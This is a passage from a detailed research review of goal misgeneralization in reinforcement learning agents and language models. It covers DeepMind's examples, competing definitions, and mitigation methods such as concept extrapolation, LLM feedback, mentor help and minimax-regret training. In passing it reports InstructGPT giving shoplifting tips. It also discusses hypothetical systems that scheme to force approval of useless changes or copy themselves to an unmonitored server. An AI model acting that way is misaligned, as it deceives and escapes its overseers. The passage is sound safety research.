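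The coin agent's behaviour clearly fits "reach the end" better than "get the coin", but it too qualifies only if light tuning would make it fetch coins. A direct experiment would train the finished agent briefly on levels with misplaced coins and compare it with a new network trained on the same levels. If the new network needed 100 million steps, the agent would qualify if it needed one million but would hardly qualify if it needed 80 million. The definition sets no threshold between the two.

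The experiments that added randomly placed coins during training show that a network of this kind learns to seek coins when its training requires it, but they do not directly show that an agent that has already learned to run right is close to doing so. Light tuning would probably work, because the agent can already jump and dodge, although reaching a coin on an awkward ledge may take skills that running right does not. DeepMind's own coin-ignoring agent earned nearly the same reward when the team made the coin invisible, so it was evidently not trying to reach coins and failing.

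A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used a more practical check. It scored policies by the proxy goal, which was never used in training, on levels where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. It also measured ordinary reward on levels where the two goals agree. The proxy scores mirrored the true scores, which suggests that the policies with low reward had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy. This rules out a general breakdown, but because the check measures skill at pursuing the proxy, it doesn't show how easily the policies could learn the intended task.

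DeepMind's team also used looser conditions to choose its examples. A system had to behave badly in the new setting, clearly keep some capabilities there, and score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task. Those capabilities did not have to be the ones the intended goal requires.

| Example | Intended goal | Goal that fits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Monster Gridworld** | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields |
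| **Tree Gridworld** | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible |
| **Evaluating Expressions** | Calculate with as few questions as possible | Ask a question, then calculate |
| **Cultural Transmission** | Visit the rewarding places | Imitate the guide |
| **InstructGPT** | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when harmful |

### Shifts that the agent causes

Monster Gridworld is a game on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains one point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to gather shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

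DeepMind trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps. Some monsters almost always survive the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does nearly as well in short episodes as one that prefers them only when it needs them. In the test, the agents trained on 25 steps kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. Training on 100 steps removed almost all of the difference.

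The failure was partial because the short-episode agents still collected apples, and their behaviour lay between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. Their training also contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since they earned points for apples and never for picking up a shield. They could still learn the proxy because, as in the maze with cheese near the corner, it worked well enough during training.

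Nobody removed the monsters between training and test. The tester merely let the episode run on, and the agent created the unfamiliar situation by destroying them. Tree Gridworld goes further and has no separate test at all. Its agent learns continually on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees, and it earns one point for each tree it chops. With $n$ trees standing, the chance that a new one appears is

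$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

With nine trees standing, the chance that a new tree grows on each step is about 0.29, so an agent that keeps the grid at that level can chop a tree roughly every three and a half steps indefinitely. The chance falls to 0.09 with one tree left and to one in a million with none.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so chopping better increased its reward. It became skilled, cleared the trees from most of the 256 copies of the grid it was learning in, and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop less, and the trees recovered. In other runs, the team reduced the minimum chance of regrowth from one in a million to zero, and the trees never grew back once a grid was cleared.

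*Goal Misgeneralization* fits this into the usual vocabulary by treating everything the agent has experienced so far as training data and the present moment as the test. The definition works, but it changes what a test score means. An ordinary benchmark gives every system the same test distribution, whereas here the distribution depends on the agent's policy. An agent that chops cautiously never has to cope with a bare grid. Two agents could therefore differ in average reward because one handles scarcity better, or because only one of them chopped enough to cause it.

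The team had a second measurement that avoids this problem. It took copies of the policy at different points in training, placed each in a grid with a fixed number of trees that grew back immediately, and compared the reward with that of a random policy and a greedy one:

$$\text{affinity} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{greedy} - \text{random}}$$

The team set the number of trees, so it could compare different policies' affinity for chopping in the same situation. Just before the collapse, the agent's affinity was clearly above zero even with one to three trees left. By the end, it was close to zero for one to six trees and rose sharply at seven.

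A reader objected that the tree example looked like a lack of capability, since a simple learner had made one mistake, learned from it and then succeeded. A more sophisticated system might have foreseen the problem. The long recovery is weak support for this objection. A capable agent is supposed to need only quick tuning, but a bare grid provides almost no experience to learn from, so any agent would have recovered slowly. A fairer test would be to put the policy from just before the collapse in well-stocked grids and measure how quickly it learned to slow down. The paper lists "chopping trees at a given speed" among the agent's capabilities, but sustainable chopping also requires choosing the speed according to how many trees are left.

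Continual learning does not remove the danger, because an agent can act on a wrong goal before training corrects it. Shah's more serious example was an AI system that copies itself to another server, where it gets no further training.

### An agent that follows the wrong guide

The Cultural Transmission example came from an agent that DeepMind had built for another purpose. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and five coloured spheres, which it must visit in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a computer-controlled guide that visited the spheres in the correct order was often present, though it could vanish partway through an episode. The agent could therefore earn a lot of reward by following the guide and remembering its route.

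The team then replaced the guide with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it around the obstacles and, averaged over 100 trials, did far worse than a random policy. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent could observe the negative reward it was collecting. When the team instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place, so the same network also showed capability misgeneralization.

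Reward alone distinguishes these two failures. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually earns 0 or 1, while one that follows the anti-expert earns a large negative score. The anti-expert works like the reversed colours in Colored MNIST.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the paper that introduced the agent, reports results that narrow down what it had learned. When the guide led correctly for 900 steps and then began to make mistakes, the agent kept following. When the guide disappeared, the agent kept repeating the route it had seen, right or wrong. These results fit "repeat the demonstrated route" better than "stay near the guide".

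The same paper makes it less certain that the example meets DeepMind's own definition. The agent could not solve the task in an episode with no guide. Ideally, an agent that meets an anti-expert would notice the first penalty and find the right order by trial and error, but this agent may not have had that skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* lists its capabilities as moving around the world and imitating another agent. If light tuning would not teach it to explore, its failure to find the right order is partly a failure of capability, even though it followed the wrong guide very competently.

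### Two early language models

The remaining examples use language models from 2021 and 2022. These models are far less capable than current ones, so the results are useful mainly for showing how the definition applies to language models.

DeepMind gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten examples. In each one, a computer asks a person for the values of two unknowns and then works out an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3. The team tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. Gopher generalized correctly to one and three unknowns. When there were none, it tended to ask an unnecessary question before answering. Given 6 + 2, for instance, it asked what 6 was, received the answer 6, and then gave the correct result.

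Gopher asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three, whereas a model that had only copied the pattern of the examples would have asked two every time. "Ask at least once, then answer" therefore describes its behaviour better. The capability condition also seems easy to meet, because rewording a prompt counts as tuning, and adding one example without unknowns might well have been enough. It is less clear that a habit picked up from ten examples should be called a "goal". The same reader who doubted the tree example called this one faulty pattern-matching. DeepMind's definition allows both descriptions, because it depends only on which goal the behaviour fits.

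"Training" also has an unusual meaning here. None of Gopher's weights changed, and the ten examples serve as the training set only for this one task. The comparison leaves out the vast amount of text on which DeepMind had trained Gopher, although that text must have influenced how the model used the examples.

InstructGPT answered questions about crime competently, and its answers included detailed tips on stealing from a grocery store. *Goal Misgeneralization* offers this only as a possible example. If OpenAI's training data contained few harmful questions, the goal "give an informative answer" would have fitted the data as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful".

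The data give this some support. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that labelers marked as sensitive 0.9% of the prompts that had demonstration answers, or about 115 of 12,725. They also marked 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model, which learned to predict people's rankings. OpenAI's broad definition of "sensitive" included political and sexual content, so requests for help with crimes were probably rarer.

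But OpenAI had also told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, and reversed that priority only for the final evaluation. A labeler who followed the training instructions might have preferred the shoplifting tips to a refusal. If so, the reward favoured the harmful answer, and the fault was reward misspecification. DeepMind's researchers asked one of InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that some labelers would have preferred the harmful answer and others would not.

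Shah suggested settling this by asking how labelers would have reacted if the model had politely declined. The example is goal misgeneralization if 60 in 100 would have preferred the refusal, but misspecification if only 40 would have, even though the model's answer is the same in both cases. OpenAI said it was still exploring refusals, so its training comparisons probably contained few of them to check. Shah expected such questions to get harder as systems grew more complicated.

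One critic replied that a reward nobody gave cannot have influenced the model, and Shah agreed that this was a reason for scepticism. He had also asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify two versions of a story. In both, an AI system earns reward for useful changes to a program, people judge those changes correctly throughout training, and after release the system forces people to approve useless ones. The second version adds that the system was planning this all along. Most researchers classed the first version as outer misalignment, roughly a fault in the reward, and nearly all classed the second as inner misalignment, a fault in what the model had learned. These answers conflict because the second version only adds detail to the first.

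Shah concluded that people should not try to sort every failure this way. CoinRun is easy to classify because a program computes its reward, and everyone agrees on what that program would have awarded in an altered level. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a looser definition, in which goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns an unintended goal that is consistent with its training data but produces undesired outputs in new situations. This definition no longer includes a test of capability. The paper also warns that faulty training inputs and faulty reasoning inside the model may not be clearly separable. It gives both as possible causes of a model flattering users, since raters may have rewarded agreement and the model may have learned to infer what each user wants to hear.

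### How DeepMind found its examples

Five examples cannot show how common a failure is, especially when researchers went looking for them. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that the team designed many of its examples to show the problem. When asked how much coaxing the examples had needed, Shah answered from memory that the cultural transmission and InstructGPT cases had needed none.

The team knew from the start which mechanism it wanted in Monster Gridworld, but the first agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. In another version the agents wandered without learning to plan a path, perhaps because apples and shields were so close together that planning helped little. Tree Gridworld began as a continual-learning version of the same game, but the team could not find an algorithm that learned it and eventually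 removed the shields. The Gopher experiment worked immediately. It came from the idea that a system that has to gather information for a task might learn to value doing so for its own sake.

The videos published with *Goal Misgeneralization* are consistent with this account. The main clips for CoinRun and Monster Gridworld are hand-picked, though randomly chosen ones are available separately. The clips of the agent following the anti-expert were chosen at random.

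In one failed attempt, the team guessed that a language model trained to summarize news articles might learn to include facts about the real world, and would then invent some when summarizing an essay that contained none. The model did sometimes invent facts, but Shah's overall impression was that it did "weird stuff" rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal. This result doesn't fit very well into the usual distinction between failures of capability and misgeneralized goals. Shah said that language models in strange circumstances still looked competent in some respects, but that his team had trouble finding any simple goal that explained what they did.

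The questioner concluded that systems can stay surprisingly competent in odd circumstances, but that by default they do not. Shah agreed about the systems of 2022 but disagreed about future ones, because he expected them to be more general and more competent. Defenders of the two-axis view had made much the same forecast, and the five examples are not evidence for or against it.

His account suggests that an arbitrary shift in 2022 usually produced broken or muddled behavior, and that clean goal misgeneralization required some luck or deliberate design. Nobody counted the attempts, so the account doesn't give a rate. *Goal Misgeneralization* proposes a better study, which would change features that never vary in training, one at a time, and count how often a wrong goal appears. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, the fixed feature is the absence of a pandemic. A scheduling assistant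 trained before COVID-19 keeps booking restaurants for a user who now prefers video calls.

The rate would also depend on what counts as goal misgeneralization. The paper's appendix includes image classifiers that detect rulers instead of tumours, or snow instead of wolves. If relying on any spurious feature counts as having a wrong goal, the failure was already common in 2022. Langosco and colleagues doubted that skill and goal can be separated in a classifier, so they would probably not have counted those cases.

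### A formal definition from 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) replace light tuning with a mathematical condition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They ask whether training can produce an AI system that honestly reports what it knows about things people cannot check. Suppose engineers train a system to judge whether programs are correct, and every label is right. The system may learn to report whether a program is correct or to predict what an engineer would say. These two behaviors give different answers only when a program has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

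They describe an environment as a set of linked random variables, and a distribution shift $\sigma$ as a change in how some of those variables behave. An agent $\Gamma$ assigns a policy $\Gamma(\sigma)$ to every shift. Let $U$ be the training objective, $\mathcal{S}$ the training distributions and $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ the new ones. Before the shift, the agent has to be optimal for the training objective:

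$$\Gamma(\sigma) \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \quad \text{for all } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

On the new distributions, it has to be optimal for some other objective $\tilde U$ and very poor by the original one:

$$\Gamma(\sigma) \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}^{\Gamma(\sigma)}_{\sigma}[U] \ll \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]$$

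DeepMind's 2022 definition requires the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal after the shift, while the other definition requires it to be capable of achieving the wrong one. The hospital robot that drives perfectly to the green door but never learned to use a lift meets the second requirement but not DeepMind's.

| Definition | Condition on competence after the shift | Robot that cannot use a lift |
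|---|---|---|
| **Langosco and colleagues, 2022** | Behaviour fits a goal better than fixed responses | Goal misgeneralization |
| *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022 | Quick tuning would achieve the intended goal | Capability misgeneralization, unless it can quickly learn to use the lift |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025 | None stated | Goal misgeneralization |
| Friedl and colleagues, 2026 | Optimal for some other objective | Goal misgeneralization |

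Friedl and colleagues prove from their definition that goal misgeneralization is possible under two conditions. First, two objectives have exactly the same best policies on every training distribution, but pursuing the second would lead to very poor results on the first elsewhere. Second, the training method might return any agent that is optimal in training. The theorem does not give a probability, and it does not account for real training methods favouring some solutions over others.

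Taken literally, the definition also includes failures that it should exclude. It places no limit on the other objective, so it has the old problem that any behaviour is optimal under some objective. If $\tilde U$ is a constant, for example, even a robot spinning on the spot counts as optimal. For some of their other theorems, Friedl and colleagues assume that the best policy changes when the environment does. Applying that assumption to $\tilde U$ would exclude the constant.

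Requiring optimal behaviour in training causes the opposite problem, because it can exclude cases that motivated the research. In Monster Gridworld, only apples earn points, so the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields have different optimal policies even in 25-step episodes. The theorem therefore does not cover that pair of goals, and an agent that values shields even slightly too much may fail the definition's first condition. DeepMind's looser wording includes this case, because it only requires both settings to "perform well" on the training data.

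## Robustness methods tried on goal misgeneralization, 2022 to 2025

If goal misgeneralization is a kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization failure, methods that improve OOD generalization should reduce it. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that some of these methods may not reduce it, or may make it worse.

### Better planning towards the wrong goal

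Their example of an agent that plans is PlaNet, from 2018. Before acting, it generates many action sequences, uses a learned transition model to predict where each one leads, and adds up the rewards that a learned reward model predicts for it. It then refines its search around the sequences that scored best.

Suppose the hospital robot plans this way, with a reward model that gives 1 for reaching the green door and 0 for anything else. Its transition model was not trained on glossy floors, so the robot gets stuck on 60 of 100 trips and leaves the samples in the corridor. Engineers then collect data on glossy floors and retrain only the transition model. The robot now leaves all 100 samples in the store, up from 40. Retraining has eliminated capability misgeneralization but more than doubled goal misgeneralization, and the robot still delivers no samples to the right place.

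The argument applies only to methods that supply no evidence about the reward in situations where the intended goal and the proxy call for different actions. If the engineers had also moved the laboratory during the extra training, the reward model would have improved too. Most of the agents in the experiments below have no separate transition and reward models, and Ngo and colleagues offer the planner only as a source of intuition about such agents.

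*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an apparent exception. Its agents propose their own targets and use a learned estimator to reject those they cannot reach. According to the paper, improving the estimator reduces both kinds of misgeneralization, because judging whether a target is reachable depends on the agent's skills, and because fewer bad targets get through. However, the paper uses "goal misgeneralization" to mean choosing an invalid target. The storeroom is easy to reach, so an accurate estimator would accept it.

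The methods that researchers tried, or could have tried, get their extra evidence from different places.

| Method | What it adds to the original training data |
|---|---|
| **Invariance** | A record of which environment each example came from |
| **Several reward hypotheses** | Images from altered levels, and one choice by a person |
| **Language-model feedback** | Runs in altered mazes, and the intended goal stated in words |
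| **Asking a mentor** | Moves chosen by an agent that trained in altered levels |
| **Minimax regret** | More practice in levels where the agent does badly, with correct rewards |

### Nobody seems to have tried invariance on a moved coin

Invariance methods were the obvious candidates from the OOD literature, but no one appears to have published a test of invariant risk minimization, or of any method derived from it, on a standard goal misgeneralization task.

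*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) tested a method called the AND-mask on CoinRun, but did not test it on goal misgeneralization. The AND-mask compares the changes that different environments would make to each weight in the network, and keeps only those that have the same direction across environments. A network trained this way to copy recorded moves did better on new levels, but these were ordinary levels with the coin in its usual place. The AND-mask would probably not have helped if the coin had been moved, for the same reason as invariant risk minimization. Every training level has the coin at the far right, so the changes that teach the network to move right would have the same direction in all the environments, and the mask would keep them.

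Related work in reinforcement learning mostly addresses other distribution shifts. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes methods that separate content, such as an object's position, from style, such as texture and lighting, and make the agent's predictions depend only on content. The misleading cue in CoinRun is a position, so a method built to ignore textures would keep it. According to the survey, these methods apply the invariance principle to the critic in actor-critic networks. That may not be enough, since the CoinRun policy ran past the wall even though its critic assigned the wall a high value.

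*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) addresses a problem closer to goal misgeneralization, which is that a reward function inferred from expert demonstrations can absorb spurious correlations. The method adds a penalty that discourages this. Policies trained on the resulting rewards did better when the environment's dynamics changed. This mainly tests whether the reward still leads to good behaviour when actions have different effects, and it does not separate the intended goal from a known proxy.

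Arjovsky and colleagues' method needs a spurious link that varies between environments. Someone could test it directly in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels in one environment and in none of the levels in the other. The proxy's reliability would then differ by at most two percentage points between the environments, compared with ten in Colored MNIST, and the method's penalty might be too weak to pick up that difference. The method would also have little to improve on in CoinRun, because Langosco and colleagues found that ordinary training with so few random coins already removed most of the failure. Mazes would be a better place to try it, because ordinary training needs more exceptions there.

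### Two guesses about the reward

Diversification methods train several models that all fit the training data but rely on different features, and then choose one. One such method gives a network several outputs and penalizes them for making similar predictions on unlabelled data. Stuart Armstrong and four colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *CoinRun* (2023), and as far as they knew they were the first to do so.

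The first agent tested was a standard one trained with every coin at the far right. On 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, it got the coin 59.13% of the time. A simple policy that randomly chooses between moving right and jumping right got it 55.50% of the time, so the standard agent probably got most of its coins only because they were on its path.

Their own system, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), works as follows:

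1. It trains on ordinary levels and records which situations brought a reward. Each record contains two consecutive images and the agent's action.
2. It explores 50 levels with random coins, mostly by moving right, and saves the first 50 time steps of each. It receives no rewards there.
3. It compares the new images with the old ones and produces two reward functions that both fit the training rewards. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other touching the coin.
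4. It shows a person a typical high-scoring image for each function and asks which is correct.
5. It trains for another 100,000 steps in altered levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

This agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. A "prudent" version that skipped the question and maximized the average of the two functions got it 65.42% of the time.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the improvement as more than fourfold because ACE beat the simple policy by 16.20 percentage points, while the standard agent beat it by only 3.63. ACE got the coin in 12.57 percentage points more of the levels than the standard agent did. Extra training is unlikely to explain the difference, since 100,000 steps is 0.05% of the original training. But Armstrong and colleagues do not report what happened in the 28.3% of levels where ACE did not get the coin. Some of those coins may have been too hard to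 reach, and the agent may have run past others. An agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins would have shown how many were within reach.

An example from Armstrong and colleagues shows how hard it is to count capability failures and goal misgeneralization separately. The standard agent stopped at the left of a level and would not go near some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin beside them, which ended the level before they could reach it. Langosco and colleagues' method would count the standard agent's behavior as a capability failure because it got stuck. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the behavior to the agent's goal, because an agent has to get past the monsters to reach the far right but not to reach the coin.

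The person's answer added one bit of information, but the agent also explored and practised in levels like those in the test. Robustness researchers usually call this domain adaptation and distinguish it from OOD generalization, where training includes no data from the new setting. The answer also helps only if one of the two functions is right. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it arrived at the coin, which was arguably the difficult step.

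In a comment on an Alignment Forum post about ACE, one reader argued that a sufficiently capable agent would notice by itself that its evidence fits both goals, try each one or ask a human, and update its beliefs. The reader added that an agent that could not do this would also be bad at science, and therefore less dangerous. This argument assumes that the agent is uncertain about its goal and wants to resolve that uncertainty. The CoinRun agent had simply learned to move right, and a more capable agent with a settled wrong goal could understand that its designers meant something else and still have no reason to change.

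### A language model as the judge

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, as the judge. They used the maze game with the cheese in or near the top right corner.

Researchers paused training after 50 million of 75 million steps, gave GPT-4 a sample of 300 recorded runs, and prompted it to predict how the mouse might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, the response included the fact that training did not separate the cheese from its location. The responses also listed other possible problems, such as larger mazes and fake cheeses, which the researchers had to set aside to pick out the relevant flaw.

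Next, the researchers built mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 runs by the paused agent. They made 1,800 pairs from these runs and asked GPT-4 which run in each pair was better. GPT-4 chose the second run 56% of the time, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model to predict these preferences. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the total rewards that it gives to two runs, the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first is

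$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

For the last 25 million steps, the mouse trained in its original mazes with this learned reward instead of the true one.

Nait El Barj and Sautory compared a mouse trained partly on a learned reward with one trained only on the true reward, for ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training. The learned reward improved results in fully random mazes for sizes 2 to 7 and size 9, most at size 4. It did not help at size 1.

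The result for size 1 shows the limits of a better reward. The reward model was trained on mazes with the cheese outside the corner, but the mouse was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner. In those mazes, rewarding the mouse for reaching the cheese favours the same behaviour as rewarding it for reaching the corner.

GPT-4 solved only 10% of 50 test mazes, each solvable in three moves or fewer. It was better at judging whether a recorded run had reached the cheese, and was right in 77 of 100 cases, half of which were successful runs. Nait El Barj and Sautory find this promising for supervising systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot do. But a few lines of code could check whether a path reaches the cheese without error. Labelling the same 1,800 pairs with such a program would have shown whether the improvement depended on GPT-4's judgement or came mainly from the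 158 runs in altered mazes.

They also use reward in the training mazes to measure capability. Every agent reached the maximum of 10 there, so the mice could navigate before the shift. A low test reward could still result from mice getting lost in unfamiliar mazes or from mice going to the corner.

### When the agent asks for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent hand over control when a situation looked unfamiliar. They did not retrain it.

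One agent was trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and a second, the mentor, on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent then played 1,000 altered levels, and the mentor chose its next move whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. The thresholds were based on the agent's uncertainty on ordinary levels. With a 20% threshold, the agent asked for help whenever it was as unsure as in the least certain fifth of its training steps. All five uncertainty measures tested were based on the probabilities the agent assigned to its possible moves.

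With any of the five, the agent got more coins than it did alone, and the five did not differ significantly. But it asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. Its uncertainty therefore did not noticeably rise when only the goal cue had moved. This makes sense for an agent that has learned to move right, because a coin on a ledge does not make the next move harder to choose.

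Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect unfamiliar images directly with Deep-SVDD, which maps training images into as small a sphere as possible and treats a new image as more unusual the farther it falls from the centre. On raw images, it worked slightly better than the uncertainty measures, and it worked better still on the agent's internal representation of them. But the requests it triggered still had no apparent connection with the coin.

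A baseline that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat all the uncertainty measures and did about as well as Deep-SVDD. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the mentor gets some chances to steer the agent before it has passed the coin. The mentor's moves were enough to raise the score, so the earlier results were not evidence that the agent could recognize unfamiliar situations.

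To see how much the timing could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the altered levels to decide when to ask. This would be impossible in most real uses because nobody has the new setting in advance.

| What the controller sees | Asks when a coin is in view | Asks when no coin is in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen image** | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| **The agent's internal representation** | 6.1% | 13.4% |

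The controller that received the screen as input learned to ask about coins. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that this representation probably does not include the coin. If so, no method that relies on it could detect that the coin had moved.

This evidence is indirect, since the second controller might have relied on ledges even if the representation retained a faint trace of the coin. Training a small classifier to read the coin's position from the representation would be a more direct test. The finding may also be specific to agents that never needed to look for the coin. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied had trained with the cheese in slightly different places, and it did track the cheese's position.

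When the mentor helps near a ledge by choosing a jump, it may be correcting the agent's goal or may just be better at jumping. Both controllers outscored the mentor playing alone, which suggests that the two agents had different skills and that part of the gain came from combining them. The coin rate does not distinguish gains from combined skills from gains due to a better goal.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2024) concluded that asking for help can "mostly yes" reduce goal misgeneralization, but added that current methods have substantial weaknesses. That conclusion is generous, since random requests for help did at least as well as informed ones in the study it summarized. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for the problem, in which an agent has no contact with experts during training and must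 decide when to hand over control in changed environments.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the rate can fall towards zero over time. The proof assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar inputs. A CoinRun agent that does not represent the coin would treat a level with a moved coin as similar to an ordinary one, and would wrongly apply what it learned from ordinary levels.

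### Training on the levels with the most regret

Each of the last three methods required someone to build levels with a misplaced coin or cheese. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and five colleagues study whether training can find such levels automatically when they are very rare.

Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns in level $\theta$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the maximum expected value over a fixed distribution of levels $\Lambda$:

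$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[V(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

A policy's regret in a level is how far it falls short of the best that any policy could do there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax expected regret trains the policy against an adversary that chooses the levels, and the policy tries to keep its regret low whatever the adversary chooses:

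$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

The first theorem in the paper describes when a proxy goal can survive ordinary training. It assumes that rewards are scaled so that $V$ lies between 0 and 1. The proxy and the intended goal conflict in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels, meaning that a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall more than $C$ short on the intended goal. In the other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly is also best for the intended goal. After the shift, the share of conflicting levels rises to $\beta$. Because real training stops a little short of the best possible average, the theorem allows it to return any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of those policies pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the intended goal,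 on average.

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in most training levels and at most 1 in the conflicting ones, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If 1% of training levels conflict and training stops within 2% of the best average, training can return this policy. If 90% of levels conflict after the shift, with $C = 0.8$, the policy loses more than 0.72. Unlike the theorem by Friedl and colleagues, this one allows rare training levels in which the two goals conflict, but neither theorem gives the probability that training will find the bad policy.

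The second theorem guarantees that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret solution is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward after any shift. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. The trained policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and this bound also covers the levels it encounters after the shift, because the adversary could have chosen any of them.

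For this to work, the adversary has to be able to build the kinds of levels the agent will meet later, and the reward has to be correct in all of them. The hospital robot would need a simulator in which the laboratory can move and a reward program that still recognizes a proper delivery when it does.

Regret also works better here than the worst-case reward that the 2021 preprint used to define OOD robustness. An adversary that minimizes reward can choose a maze where walls surround the cheese, so every policy gets 0 and the agent learns nothing. The regret in that maze is also 0, because no policy could do better, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that minimized reward, usually about 80% of the mazes it collected were impossible, compared with about 18% from the ordinary generator. The resulting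 agents performed poorly even in familiar mazes.

The main experiments compare ordinary training with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a collection of the 4,096 levels with the highest regret. It alternates between checking new levels for high regret and training the agent on levels from the collection. ACCEL, a more advanced method, also makes small changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding or removing walls, so that one useful level can produce many similar ones. In these experiments, the changes could not turn an ordinary level into a conflicting one.

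Neither method normally has access to the best possible reward in a level. One estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. For comparison, the researchers also used the exact maximum, calculated by a program that solves each maze.

The experiments used three small grid worlds and varied the share of conflicting training levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

| Grid world | Proxy goal | Conflicting levels that ordinary training needed | Regret-based training |
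|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheese in the Corner** | Go to the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some below that |
| **Cheese on a Dish** | Go to the dish | About 1% | Some versions worked at lower shares |
| **Keys and Chests** | Collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL worked at every share with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

With exact regret, ACCEL worked in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 conflicted. Replay with estimated regret was the weakest version overall. The regret-based runs took nearly twice as long as ordinary training because they played extra levels to estimate regret.

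The failure in Keys and Chests came from inaccurate regret estimates. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and an agent that wastes time on keys has never opened more than one chest there. Its best and latest rewards are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is about 2. The adversary then drops the level, which could have corrected the agent. ACCEL did worse than replay, apparently because its ability to copy levels let it follow the bad estimates further. Of all these experiments, this one came nearest to the outcome that Ngo and colleagues warned about, since a method known for improving generalization did worse than ordinary training. However, poor level selection caused this result, not a more skilful pursuit of keys.

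Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the successful agents in one maze with the cheese in 122 positions and found "blind spots" where some still failed. None of the main methods could help when no training level put the intended goal and the proxy goal in conflict, because the adversary had no such level to find or copy. ACCEL succeeded even then if its edits could move the cheese, but in that version a person had already decided that the cheese's position might change.

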